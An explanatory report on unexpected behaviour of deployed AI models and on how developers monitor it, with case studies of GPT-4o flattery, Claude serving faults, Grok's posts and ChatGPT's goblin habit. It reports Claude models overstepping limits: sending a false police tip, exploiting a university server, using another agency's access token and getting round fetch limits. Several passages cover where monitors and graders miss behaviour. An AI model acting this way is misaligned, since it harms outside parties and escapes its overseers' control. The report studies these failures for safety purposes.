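OpenAI does not expect the simulation to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one message in 200,000, and recommends adversarial testing for rarer dangers. The rare-event estimators described earlier might allow the simulation to measure rarer behaviour, but using them requires a definition of that behaviour.

It also generates only one reply per conversation, so it can't show how a user and a new model respond to each other over days or weeks. Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement in early experiments with several replies. This result may not hold for agents that work on their own for long periods, and OpenAI says that tests of such models should match real tasks in both length and kind.

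A bigger difficulty arises when a new model can do something the old one could not. People seldom ask for things they know a model can't do, so the old conversations will contain few such requests. Changes in the conversations from one GPT-5 model to the next caused only modest errors, but Williams and colleagues warn that this is little evidence of what would happen after a sudden gain in abilities.

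Results from WildChat give some idea of how much larger the errors could become. Its conversations are short and include little of the tool use that people now ask of models. Sheahan and Carroll found that errors were about 37 times as large for the six kinds of misbehaviour most closely connected with tool use as for the others. Old conversations still predicted models' behaviour in ordinary chat fairly well, but did so poorly where people's use of models had changed.

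All of the openings, including the public ones, came from people using a deployed model. Deployment simulation can therefore reveal some of a new model's behaviour before release only because people have used earlier models. A company launching an entirely new kind of product would have no suitable conversations to replay. It could collect some in a limited trial, much as OpenAI did when its staff used GPT-5.6 Sol before the public did, but that trial would itself be a small deployment.

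## Which behaviours came to light only in live use, and why?

Developers have sometimes published detailed explanations after one of their models behaved unexpectedly. Five such cases from 2025 and 2026 show what caused the behaviour, who noticed it, and whether a practical test could have found it sooner.

### A ChatGPT update that flattered its users

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out a new version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning that it told people what they wanted to hear. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

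OpenAI's staff watched early use and read feedback for two days, and by Sunday 27 April they could see that something was wrong. Late that night they changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the problem to training. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested separately. One of them rewarded the model for responses that users had marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

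An extra reward can reverse what a model learns. In a simplified example, an honest response scores 0.8 for quality and 0.5 for user approval, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If approval counts one-fifth as much as quality, the honest response totals 0.90 and the flattering one 0.78, so training favours honesty. If approval counts as much as quality, the totals are 1.3 and 1.5, and training favours flattery.

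OpenAI asks experienced staff to talk to each new model before release, and a few of them reported that this one's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They were more worried about its tone and style than about sycophancy, which nobody had explicitly asked them to check. The automated tests looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. OpenAI released the model on the basis of these results and later described that decision as "the wrong call".

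A feasible test would probably have caught the flattery. OpenAI could have sent both versions a few hundred bad business plans, mistaken claims and angry messages, then compared how often each agreed with the user. Its published rules for model behaviour already discouraged sycophancy, and its staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o, but its release process included no test for it. OpenAI promised to add one and to treat personality problems as grounds for blocking a release.

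The trial with a small group of users was a limited deployment, and it produced evidence of the problem. OpenAI missed that evidence because it was measuring whether people liked the responses, and people often like flattery.

### Three faults on Claude's servers

In early August 2025, some users complained that Claude's answers had become worse. According to Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), the company at first found these complaints hard to distinguish from the normal variation in feedback. It began investigating in late August, as the complaints grew more frequent, and found three separate faults in the software and servers that ran the models:

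- *Misdirected requests.* From 5 August, some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers that engineers had set up for much longer texts. The fault affected 0.8 per cent of the model's requests at first. On 29 August, a routine change to the way the system shared out requests made it much more common.
- *Corrupted output.* From 25 August, a wrong setting on some servers occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context. An English answer might suddenly contain Thai or Chinese characters.
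- *Lost tokens.* New code for choosing tokens, also introduced on 25 August, exposed an older fault in the compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for a chip. The server sometimes failed to find the most probable tokens.

InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that the misdirection fault affected 16 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour. A conversation that reached the wrong server tended to return to it, so some people got a run of bad answers while others saw nothing unusual.

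The early complaints were ambiguous because the fault affected too few requests to stand out from ordinary poor responses. Suppose 2 per cent of responses are poor without the fault, and the fault spoils half of the requests it affects. If it affects 0.8 per cent of requests, the share of poor responses rises to only about 2.4 per cent, and graders would have to check about 5,000 responses before that rise reached two standard errors. If it affects 16 per cent, the share rises to nearly 10 per cent, and a few dozen responses would be enough.

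The lost tokens resulted from a mismatch between number formats. The model computed token probabilities in BF16, but the compiler converted some steps to the more precise FP32, so different parts of the program could identify different tokens as the most probable. Anthropic had seen a related problem in December 2024, when its software occasionally dropped the most probable token at a temperature of zero, and had added a workaround. In August 2025 its engineers believed they had fixed the cause, so they removed the workaround. Its removal exposed a deeper fault in the fast, approximate method that the servers used to find the most probable tokens.

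That fault appeared only with certain batch sizes and model configurations, and it could appear or disappear when engineers switched on debugging tools. The same prompt might therefore work on one request and fail on the next. Anthropic eventually replaced the approximate method with an exact one, accepting a small loss of speed.

Anthropic's tests had not shown the decline that users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations where things had gone wrong. The three faults also produced different symptoms on different hardware, which made it harder to see that there was more than one cause. Anthropic's public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), shows that engineers added Claude Opus 3 as an affected model as late as 12 September and closed the incident five days later.

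Testing Claude on a separate research server would not have revealed these faults, because Claude's weights were unchanged. Engineers could have found the corrupted output by sending fixed prompts through the real servers after each software change and searching the responses for unexpected characters. Anthropic has since added such a check. Engineers could have found the lost tokens by comparing the approximate method with the exact one at many batch sizes. Misdirected requests would have been harder to detect from responses while they were rare, but a record of which server handled each request would have shown them.

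### Grok's offensive posts

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, replies to posts on the social network X. In July 2025 some of its replies praised Adolf Hitler, and in others it called itself "MechaHitler". Users shared the posts within hours.

In a public apology a few days later, xAI attributed the posts to a software update that had reactivated old code for about 16 hours. The code added instructions to the model's context, and xAI said the underlying language model had not changed. One instruction described Grok as unafraid to offend politically correct people, and another was to match the tone and context of the post it was answering. Grok therefore tended to reply to hateful posts in the same style.

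xAI found the responsible lines by removing instructions and observing how Grok's responses changed. It could have run the same experiment before the update. Replaying a few thousand recent discussions from X, including some extremist ones, would very likely have produced offensive replies, because the instructions affected how Grok responded to posts people were already writing. This assumes xAI's explanation is complete, which outsiders can't fully check without the company's internal code.

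### Changes that users cannot see

OpenAI replaced GPT-4o's weights, xAI changed Grok's instructions, and Anthropic changed Claude's serving software, all while keeping the same names. A response depends on all three of these components as well as the user's prompt, so a user who typed the same words before and after a change was not repeating the same experiment.

OpenAI did not announce its April 2025 update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle. It had already made five major updates to the personality and helpfulness of ChatGPT's models since May 2024. It later concluded that there is "no such thing as a 'small' launch" and admitted that its release notes had included too little information about this update. On the Sunday night, the company also changed ChatGPT's behaviour by editing its instructions, without changing the weights.

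When a familiar model starts giving worse answers, users can't easily tell whether they were unlucky with sampling, the company changed something, or their own requests became harder. Some suspect that the company is saving money by serving a weaker model. Anthropic denied this in its 2025 postmortem, stating that it never lowers quality because of demand or server load. That statement describes its policy, but load may still have affected who received a bad answer, because the lost-token fault depended on batch size, which varies with load.

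In April 2026, users made similar complaints about Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Fortune (2026) reported that some subscribers had cancelled and that a senior AI executive at the chip company AMD had called the tool "unusable for complex engineering tasks". Users said they felt "gaslit" by the company's early responses, and Anthropic later published a postmortem.

Customers can partly protect themselves by regularly running a fixed set of prompts. They have to run each prompt several times, because a single changed answer may be due to sampling. Even then, they can't tell from a clear change in the results whether the weights, the instructions or the server changed.

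### Why ChatGPT began to mention goblins

Some surprises are harmless. After OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and the company started to look for verbal habits. A safety researcher had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times in its answers and asked colleagues to include them in the search. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175 per cent since the release, and its use of "gremlin" by 52 per cent.

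The company did not find this alarming until the habit became much stronger in GPT-5.4, the following March. Its staff then noticed that goblins appeared mostly in responses to users who had selected the "Nerdy" personality for ChatGPT. This setting accounted for 2.5 per cent of all responses but 66.7 per cent of the mentions of goblins. On average, Nerdy responses therefore mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as other responses did.

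OpenAI had instructed the Nerdy personality to use playful language, which explained part of the difference. To explain the rest, its staff compared responses to the same training tasks with and without the creature words. The reward signal for the Nerdy personality gave higher scores to the versions with creatures in 76.2 per cent of the datasets they examined, which nobody had intended.

But a third of the mentions of goblins appeared in responses without the Nerdy setting. OpenAI tracked both kinds of response during training and found that mentions of goblins increased by nearly the same proportion in each, although it had rewarded only the Nerdy ones. It thinks the habit spread partly through a loop in which rewarded responses mentioned goblins, developers reused some of the model's responses as examples for later training, and the model then mentioned goblins more readily.

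OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, removed the reward signal and filtered creature words from the training data. But GPT-5.5 had already begun training, and employees noticed its frequent mentions of goblins as soon as they tested it in Codex. They added an instruction to suppress mentions of the creatures. Some users later found this instruction in published code, according to Gizmodo.

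OpenAI could have found the habit before releasing GPT-5.1. If "goblin" appeared in 10 of 100,000 replies from the previous model, a 175 per cent rise would bring that to 27 or 28, which is unlikely to happen by chance. A program could compare the frequency of every word in the two models' replies without anyone having to think of goblins first. With tens of thousands of words to compare, a few others would rise by chance, so someone would have to check the list. That person might still decide, as OpenAI initially did, that a small increase in mentions of goblins didn't matter.

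### A false tip about a murder

On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a website used by the Philadelphia police. In an automated test, Anthropic had asked the model to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page described the murder and included a form for information from the public.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the message, in which Claude wrote that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" near the street named on the page. The page did not describe a suspect. Claude left the name and contact fields empty and submitted the form.

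Anthropic had forbidden the model to sign in to websites, open accounts, buy things, give out personal details or send anything destructive, but not to submit forms. The company thinks Claude was only producing example content for the task and was not trying to mislead anyone, though it says further analysis may change this view.

The tip had no effect on the investigation. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the website marked it as spam and never forwarded it to the police. Anthropic did not discover the tip until 28 September, 72 days after Claude sent it, and the police learned of it only when Anthropic told them in October. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

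The tip was one of several cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). In another, Claude Mythos Preview could not reach a university's scientific tool, but found a script on the university's server that would return any file. It used the script to copy the script's own code, then exploited a flaw in that code to run commands on the server. Claude Mythos 5, working on a researcher's statistics project, took an access token from a state agency's public dashboard and used it to query a database without paying the fee. Models also used link-shortening services to get around limits on their tool for fetching web pages.

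Anthropic describes most of these actions as "persistence", in which Claude meets an obstacle and works around it instead of stopping. The company judged that the actions had "minimal real-world impact". It has since built software that blocked every case in the report when engineers tested it.

A practical test could have caught the false tip, because the model needed only a form and a page about a crime. Engineers could have copied a variety of web pages to a closed network, let the model work on them, and checked what it submitted. The university case would have been harder to anticipate, because they would have needed an imitation server with the same weakness, or at least one with some unexpected route around an obstacle. Real websites contain many such weaknesses that no tester has thought of.

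### Contact with the real world before release

The false tip that reached a real police website arose in an evaluation, and the database query arose in Anthropic's internal use. A model can therefore act on the real world without being publicly released.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four evaluations in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet. One incident, in January 2026, involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic missed it when it first searched about 141,000 transcripts, but found it in August.

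These incidents show that a model can face real conditions without being released to the public, although the word "deployment" tends to merge the two. Real conditions may well be necessary for finding some behaviour, since a simulated server has only the weaknesses that its builders gave it. A developer can provide some of those conditions by connecting an unreleased model to the internet in a test. Such a test isn't necessarily safer for the rest of the world than a public release. The university and the police had not agreed to take part in Anthropic's tests, and a release would at least have let them know that the model existed.

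Anthropic responded by suspending live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. The suspension protects other people's websites, but testers can't observe how a model would treat those sites and will have to rely on copies and simulations, which have the limits described above.

### How much of this was due to chance?

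The table sorts the cases by main cause. The flattery case appears twice because OpenAI both changed the model and discounted a warning about it.

| Cause | Case | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Chance in sampling alone | None | |
| A changed model | Flattery in GPT-4o | About 3 days to begin withdrawing it |
| A changed model | Goblins in the GPT-5 series | About 4 months to trace the cause |
| Changed instructions or software | Faults on Claude's servers | About a month to begin fixing the earliest |
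| Changed instructions or software | Grok's offensive posts | About 16 hours to stop them |
| An unfamiliar situation | False police tip | 72 days to discover it |
| A discounted warning | Flattery in GPT-4o | Before release |

If every developer had removed non-determinism by using greedy decoding on a batch-invariant server, GPT-4o would still have flattered people, because training had made flattering responses more likely. Grok would still have received the same instructions and the same hateful posts. Mentions of goblins might have disappeared from some answers and appeared every time in others, but the reward that encouraged them would have remained.

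The role of sampling in the false tip is less clear. The tip came from one run on one page, and sampling may have influenced both the task that Claude invented and the words it typed. Claude might have left the form alone on a second attempt. Anthropic has not published how often the model behaved this way, so outsiders cannot tell whether the tip was a rare or a typical response to such a page. Greedy decoding would have made the model respond to the same page in the same way each time, but another page could still have led to a false report.

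Of the three faults, the lost tokens on Claude's servers were the most closely related to non-determinism, because that fault depended on batch size. A batch-invariant server would probably have made the fault easier to find, since a failing request would have failed every time. Such a server would not necessarily have removed the fault, which in its earlier form had also affected requests at a temperature of zero. The other two faults came from a routing error and a wrong setting.

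At most two of the five cases depended on non-determinism to any important extent, and it was not the whole cause of either. Variation between responses mainly made problems harder to recognise. A user who received one strange answer from Claude in August 2025 could not tell whether it was random variation or a fault, and even Anthropic needed weeks of complaints to recognise the problem.

Developers could have found most of these behaviours before public release by testing for flattery, replaying discussions from X, counting words and testing with copied web pages. Real conditions were most necessary for finding the faults in Claude's serving system, which varied with its traffic. Engineers can simulate heavy traffic, but they would have had to reproduce the same mixture of hardware, routing and batch sizes.

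### Surprises that never become public

These five cases are not a representative sample of unexpected model behaviour. Developers usually publish a long explanation after users have complained, newspapers have reported the problem, or another organisation has suffered its effects. A strange behaviour that a tester finds and an engineer quickly fixes may leave no public record.

Published cases alone can't show whether testing or public use uncovers more unexpected behaviours. Suppose a model has 100 of them. Testers find 90 before release, and the company mentions nine of those in its reports. The public finds the other ten, all of which reach the press. A reader would know of 19 unexpected behaviours, more than half of them discovered after release, even though testing had caught 90 per cent.

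Developers do report some of the unexpected behaviour they find before release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 covered a wide range of pre-release tests, including the company's first detailed alignment assessment. One surprise was that two copies of Opus 4, left to talk to each other at length, tended to drift into spiritual themes. Such documents reduce the bias, but the developer still chooses what to include. OpenAI's staff noticed the goblins in GPT-5.5 during testing, and the public might never have heard about it if people had not already complained about goblins in earlier models.

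Disclosure can also depend on outside pressure. Bot Mutiny, citing The Verge, reports that Google's Gemini guessed its way into the websites of three real companies during a security test in May 2026. Google did not disclose this until the Wall Street Journal approached it. Until then, any public count of surprises found in testing would have left the incident out.

Even a voluntary report may lack the figures needed to judge how common a behaviour is. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, points out that Anthropic's October report gives neither the number of incidents nor the number of transcripts reviewed. A handful of unintended actions in 1,000 runs would be a far higher rate than the same number in 100 million. Bot Mutiny reports that Conrad Stosz of Transluce, which studies AI oversight, welcomed the disclosure but said it showed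 the need for independent verification.

The public record is also biased in the other direction, because it leaves out behaviour that occurs in live use but that nobody recognises. The Philadelphia police had the false tip in their website's records for more than two months, filed as spam. If Anthropic had not searched its own transcripts, the tip would not have been counted among the surprises found in testing or in deployment.

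## How are deployed models monitored, and what does monitoring miss?

Real use reveals unexpected behaviour only if someone notices it among millions of ordinary responses. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report for NIST, the US standards agency, draws on three workshops and 87 papers to survey how organisations try to do this. It gives two main reasons for monitoring: tests before release cannot reproduce the variety of real use, and a model may respond differently to the same input. The first reason is stronger, because a developer can measure run-to-run variation before release by repeating each prompt.

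Rao and colleagues found no agreed standard for monitoring. One workshop participant said it was "often unclear what exactly to monitor and how". But OpenAI and Anthropic have both published their methods, which have much in common.

### Sampling and grading

A developer first decides which responses to examine. Sampling at random lets the developer estimate how common a behaviour is, while selecting responses that are likely to be problematic finds more cases for the same effort. Automated graders, usually language models with written instructions, then flag suspicious responses in the sample.

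Sheahan describes a targeted search at OpenAI in which graders looked for ChatGPT conversations where the user's mood got worse, then considered whether ChatGPT had done something wrong that might explain it. These conversations were about twice as likely as others to contain a violation of OpenAI's published rules for model behaviour. The graders had no list of faults to look for, and in one conversation they found that ChatGPT had kept promising to finish work in the background, which it could not do, while the user waited for hours.

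A search like this finds examples efficiently but can still miss most of the problems. If the user's mood worsens in 10 per cent of conversations, and those conversations are twice as likely as the rest to contain a violation, they account for only about 18 per cent of the conversations with violations. Behaviour that pleases users, such as GPT-4o's flattery, would be especially easy to miss.

Developers, like customers, can also run a fixed set of prompts at regular intervals. *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management* (2026) proposes comparing the whole distribution of responses with that of the previous period and with that of the original model. Suppose a model endorses a bad business plan in 20 per cent of its responses at release, and the figure rises by one percentage point a week. With 100 responses a week, each weekly figure has a standard error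 of at least 4 points, so a one-point change is too small to detect reliably. After 15 weeks the gap from the original figure is 15 points, or about 2.4 standard errors of the difference, which is unlikely to be chance.

### Grouping conversations by topic

Anthropic wanted to find problems that nobody had listed, without having its staff read millions of private conversations. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe the tool it built, which uses Claude to summarise and sort them:

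1. Claude summarises each conversation, for example by describing the task the user wanted done, and leaves out private details.
2. Software converts each summary into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and groups summaries whose numbers are close together.
3. The software discards groups that come from too few accounts or conversations.
4. Claude gives each remaining group a title and description, then removes any group whose description still contains private information.
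5. Claude arranges the groups into broader categories, which staff can explore on a map.

In a test on 19,476 artificial conversations with known topics, Clio put 94 per cent in the right category, compared with 5 per cent for random guessing. Processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

Clio revealed abuse that no single conversation would have shown. Many accounts were asking Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. Each request was harmless by itself, but the accounts were working together, and Anthropic removed them.

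The company also used Clio to check its existing graders against Claude's own ratings. The graders flagged only 60 per cent of conversations in which users asked for an uncensored novel with extreme sexual and violent content, and 31 per cent of those in which users asked for unrestricted role-play on sensitive themes. They also often flagged harmless job applications and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons creatures.

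Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio is not useful for finding rare behaviour, because a single extreme case does not form a group. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a study of how private information can leak from such summaries, gives 50 conversations as an example of a minimum group size. A behaviour that occurs in one in 100,000 conversations would appear about ten times in a sample of a million, too few to meet that minimum. Anthropic drops the minimum in its safety investigations, where a few authorised staff can trace the results to individual accounts.

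Anthropic has since renamed the tool Anthropic Insights and let three outside research groups use it, each on about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. Anthropic (2026) reports that the results depend on how researchers word their questions to Claude. Bad wording can produce misleading categories, and these errors are hard to catch because nobody reads the conversations. The researchers tested their questions on the public WildChat conversations, but some that worked well there gave misleading results on real Claude traffic.

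### Complaints, staged release and rollback

Complaints can reveal faults that a grader could not have recognised. In one of Sheahan's examples, a user asked for an Excel macro to delete certain data, and ChatGPT wrote one that deleted entire rows. The request was ambiguous, so the mistake became clear only when the user ran the macro and reported that all their data was gone. But complaints don't show how common a fault is, because many users who encounter it never report it.

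Regular human reviews can have the same limitation. Developers of a maternal health assistant, described in *MATRI* (2026), reviewed its conversations every week for missed emergencies, calculation errors and other faults. They used the reviews to find recurring problems, not to estimate an overall rate of safe or accurate answers.

In a staged release, a developer gives a new model to a small share of users first. If a serious problem appears at any stage, the developer can roll back to the previous version. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that surveys AI companies about safety, that it can quickly roll back a model worldwide or restrict its functions, such as its use of tools, and gave the flattering version of GPT-4o as an example. But a developer can start a rollback only after someone has noticed the problem.

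### Why most flags can be false alarms

When bad responses are rare, even an accurate grader can be wrong about most of the responses it flags. Suppose one response in 10,000 is bad, and a grader catches 90 per cent of bad responses but wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of good ones. The table shows the results for a million responses.

| | Bad responses | Good responses |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | about 1,000 |
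| Not flagged | 10 | about 998,900 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 |

Only 90 of the 1,090 flags are correct, or about 8 per cent. In general, let p be the share of responses that are bad, r the share of bad responses that the grader catches, and f the share of good responses that it wrongly flags. Then

share of flags that are correct = pr / (pr + (1 − p)f)

Catching more of the bad responses hardly increases the share of flags that are correct. Even if the grader caught all 100, only 9 per cent of its flags would be correct. Cutting the share of other responses it wrongly flags from 0.1 to 0.01 per cent would raise the share of correct flags from 8 to 47 per cent.

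A second review of the flagged responses has a similar effect. Suppose a second grader confirms 90 per cent of the correct flags and only 1 per cent of the false ones. It will confirm 81 correct flags and about ten false ones, so about 89 per cent of the confirmed flags will be correct. The second grader also reads only 1,090 responses instead of a million, so the developer can use a slower and more careful one. However, the two graders together catch 81 per cent of bad responses, compared with 90 per cent for the first grader alone.

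The second grader must also make different mistakes from the first. If both tend to wrongly flag the same harmless conversations, and the second confirms half of the first's false flags, only about 14 per cent of the confirmed flags will be correct.

*Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026) tested a two-stage system for finding responses that might harm users psychologically. A classifier that needs little compute screened the responses and passed the suspicious ones to a language model. This cut the language model's work by 73 per cent on the study's test data and by 97.1 per cent on WildChat. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a system with more stages, which monitors how the company's own staff use its models. Probes first check the model's internal activations for signs of trouble. Later stages use a model as reviewer, an investigating agent and an automated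 investigation before people respond.

Later stages can't recover anything the first stage misses. In the example above, the ten missed responses are among almost a million that nobody reviews, and a person would have to read about 100,000 of them to find one. Developers therefore have difficulty learning what share of bad responses their graders catch. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* reports that its tests on outside data generally could not establish that share, or how common the behaviour was.

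False flags also distort estimates of prevalence. The grader in the example flags 0.109 per cent of responses, 11 times the true rate of bad responses. A developer who knows r and f can correct for this, but the correction is sensitive to small errors in f. If the developer believes f is 0.1 per cent when it is really 0.11 per cent, the corrected estimate will still be about twice the true rate.

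OpenAI faced this difficulty when it estimated how many ChatGPT users showed signs of possible psychosis or mania. According to The Decoder, it put the figure at about 0.07 per cent of weekly users, or roughly 560,000 out of 800 million. City AM's article *ChatGPT* quotes the company's warning that "even small measurement differences can significantly affect these numbers". A detector that wrongly flagged 0.1 per cent of users would produce about 800,000 false cases, more than the whole estimate.

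### How long does detection take?

How long a developer takes to detect a behaviour depends on how rare it is and how many responses the developer grades. By the rule of three, a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one case requires about 3/(pr) graded responses, where p is the share of responses that show the behaviour and r is the share of those that the grader catches. For example, a developer might grade a random 10,000 of the ten million responses its service produces each day, using a grader that catches 90 per cent of bad responses.

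| True rate | Time for a 95% chance of catching a case | Bad responses by then |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 8 hours | about 3,300 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3.3 days | about 3,300 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 33 days | about 3,300 |
| 1 in 1 million | 11 months | about 3,300 |

The number of bad responses is the same in every row because a rarer behaviour takes longer to find but occurs less often in the meantime. If the developer grades a share s of all traffic, the number is 3/(sr), which doesn't depend on how often the behaviour occurs. If the behaviour is an odd turn of phrase, 3,300 bad responses do little harm, but if it is dangerous medical advice, someone may die before the grader flags a case.

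A staged release reduces the number of bad responses that occur before detection only if the developer grades a larger share of the early traffic. Suppose the new model goes to 1 per cent of users, who receive 100,000 responses a day. If the developer still grades one response in 1,000, detection takes 100 times as long as in a full release, and about 3,300 bad responses still occur first. If the developer keeps grading 10,000 responses a day, now one in ten, the number falls to about 33.

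Someone must also recognise the case once the grader has flagged it. At a rate of one in 10,000, the grader produces about one correct flag a day and ten false ones. Reviewers who read every flag could find the problem within days. If they watched only the daily total, its rise from about 10 flags to 10.9 would take about seven weeks to reach two standard errors, and by then the service would have given about 50,000 bad responses.

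### The comparison with drug safety

Drug regulators have dealt with the same problem for decades. Companies typically test a new medicine on a few thousand people before approval, so a side effect that harms one patient in 10,000 will probably not appear until many more people take it. Regulators therefore collect reports of suspected side effects from doctors, patients and manufacturers once the medicine is on sale.

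These reports don't show how many people took the drug without harm, so analysts compare drugs. One common measure, the proportional reporting ratio, is the share of a drug's reports that mention a particular side effect, divided by the same share for other drugs. If 30 out of 1,000 reports about a new drug mention liver damage, compared with 1,000 out of 100,000 reports about other drugs, the ratio is 3. A high ratio is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove that the drug caused the damage. OpenAI's staff made a similar comparison between mentions of goblins with and without the Nerdy personality.

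Such reports work best for unusual harms. Doctors may quickly notice a rare condition in people who have just started a new drug, but heart attacks in older patients don't surprise them. The painkiller rofecoxib, sold as Vioxx, was on the market for five years before its maker withdrew it in 2004, after a clinical trial showed it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. Anthropic had a similar difficulty in August 2025, when the faults on its servers produced answers that looked like Claude's ordinary mistakes.

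AI models differ from drugs in several ways, some of which make monitoring easier for AI developers. A developer that hosts its own model can count the model's responses. It can also rerun the model on the same prompt with the suspected cause removed, as xAI did with Grok's instructions, which a doctor cannot do with a patient who has already taken a drug. Rolling back a hosted model also removes it for everyone, whereas people may still have a withdrawn medicine at home.

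AI models are also harder to monitor than medicines because a model can change under the same name, while a medicine keeps the same ingredients for years. Last month's evidence about a model may therefore no longer apply. A new version can reach hundreds of millions of people within days. Harm may also occur outside the conversation, and Tamkin and colleagues note that Clio cannot show what people do after a chat ends.

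Drug regulators also hold the reports, whereas most data about chatbot use stays with the companies. Independent databases of AI incidents exist, but each has its own criteria. Participants in the NIST workshops complained that these efforts depend heavily on news coverage.

### What developers cannot see

Monitoring misses some real use because of privacy rules and contracts. Williams and colleagues excluded ChatGPT's Temporary Chats from their study. Anthropic's published Clio results leave out business customers, and even its safety investigations exclude some organisations whose contracts prevent it from retaining their data. Results from the remaining conversations may not apply to business customers, who probably use models for different tasks and more often through agents.

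Businesses that build products on another company's model can observe their own customers, but not the model's training data or internal workings. Rao and colleagues add that some employees use AI at work through personal accounts, which their employers can't monitor.

Graders that check for a fixed list of faults miss any fault that isn't on it. A grader that checks for harassment would not flag mentions of goblins, however frequent. Open-ended searches reduce this problem, but OpenAI's search relied on users' reactions, and Clio needs a group of similar conversations. Both could miss a rare fault that users don't notice.

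Even a correct flag comes too late if an agent has already done something that cannot be undone, such as deleting the only copy of a customer's file. To prevent this, the developer must check actions before they happen, but false alarms then interrupt people's work. If the check wrongly blocks 0.1 per cent of legitimate actions, a task with 300 actions has about a 26 per cent chance of at least one false alarm. Developers can limit the checks to actions that are hard to undo, such as payments and deletions, but they have to identify these in advance. For example, Anthropic had not thought to forbid Claude to submit forms before it sent its false tip to the Philadelphia police.

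A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up most of these methods. Anyone can download the model, run it privately and alter it with further training, and the developer receives no record of the responses. It cannot recall the copies. It can release a corrected version but cannot make anyone switch. Unless it also runs the model as a service, it has to rely on complaints and outside research to learn how the model behaves in use.

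### Monitoring and reporting duties

The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to monitor them after release and to report serious incidents. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the rules that define high-risk systems and set most of the requirements for them. These rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems the Act lists by use, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by certain EU safety laws, such as medical devices.

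The amendment did not expressly postpone the articles on monitoring and incident reporting. But those articles apply only to high-risk systems, so in practice the duties will presumably begin on the same dates. Systems already on the market by then will be exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Every provider will need a written monitoring plan, and the European Commission must publish guidance and a template for the plan by 2 September 2027.

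Providers will normally have 15 days to report a serious incident, and two days if an infringement affects several member states, according to AI CERTs, a training company. Reports usually go to national authorities. If the same company made both the system and the general-purpose model inside it, the report will generally go to the EU's AI Office instead. The law firm Freshfields (2025) says that the Commission's draft guidance treats the reports partly as an early warning for authorities.

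Ordinary chatbots are usually not high-risk systems under the Act, but since August 2025 a separate article has required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to track and report serious incidents.

*California Senate Bill 53* (2025) covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Since 1 January 2026 they have had to report any "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Fines can reach $1 million per violation (CalMatters, 2025).

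The law defines four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them without permission, and this results in death or injury.
- Harm results from a "catastrophic risk", which means a foreseeable risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion of damage, in one of several specified ways.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
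- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

None of the five cases described earlier, from GPT-4o's flattery to the false police tip, appears to meet this definition. California law therefore lets developers decide whether to disclose most of the unexpected behaviour they find.

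The public can also submit reports through an online portal from the *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, part of the state's Office of Emergency Services. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law, but from 2027 the office must give the legislature and governor an anonymised summary each year.

California's definition of deployment includes making a model available for others to copy or modify, so it covers models with published weights. But the 15-day limit for reporting starts only when the developer discovers an incident, and the developer of such a model may not learn of one unless someone else reports it.

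## Does unpredictability excuse those who build or deploy a model?

Suppose a software company sells an AI agent that tidies people's computers, using a model from another developer. One day the agent deletes a customer's only copies of her family photographs. Nobody told it to, and it had never done so in testing. The company and the developer might defend themselves like this:

1. Nobody could have foreseen that the agent would delete these photographs.
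2. Nobody is responsible for harm that they could not have foreseen.
3. Therefore nobody is responsible for the deletion.

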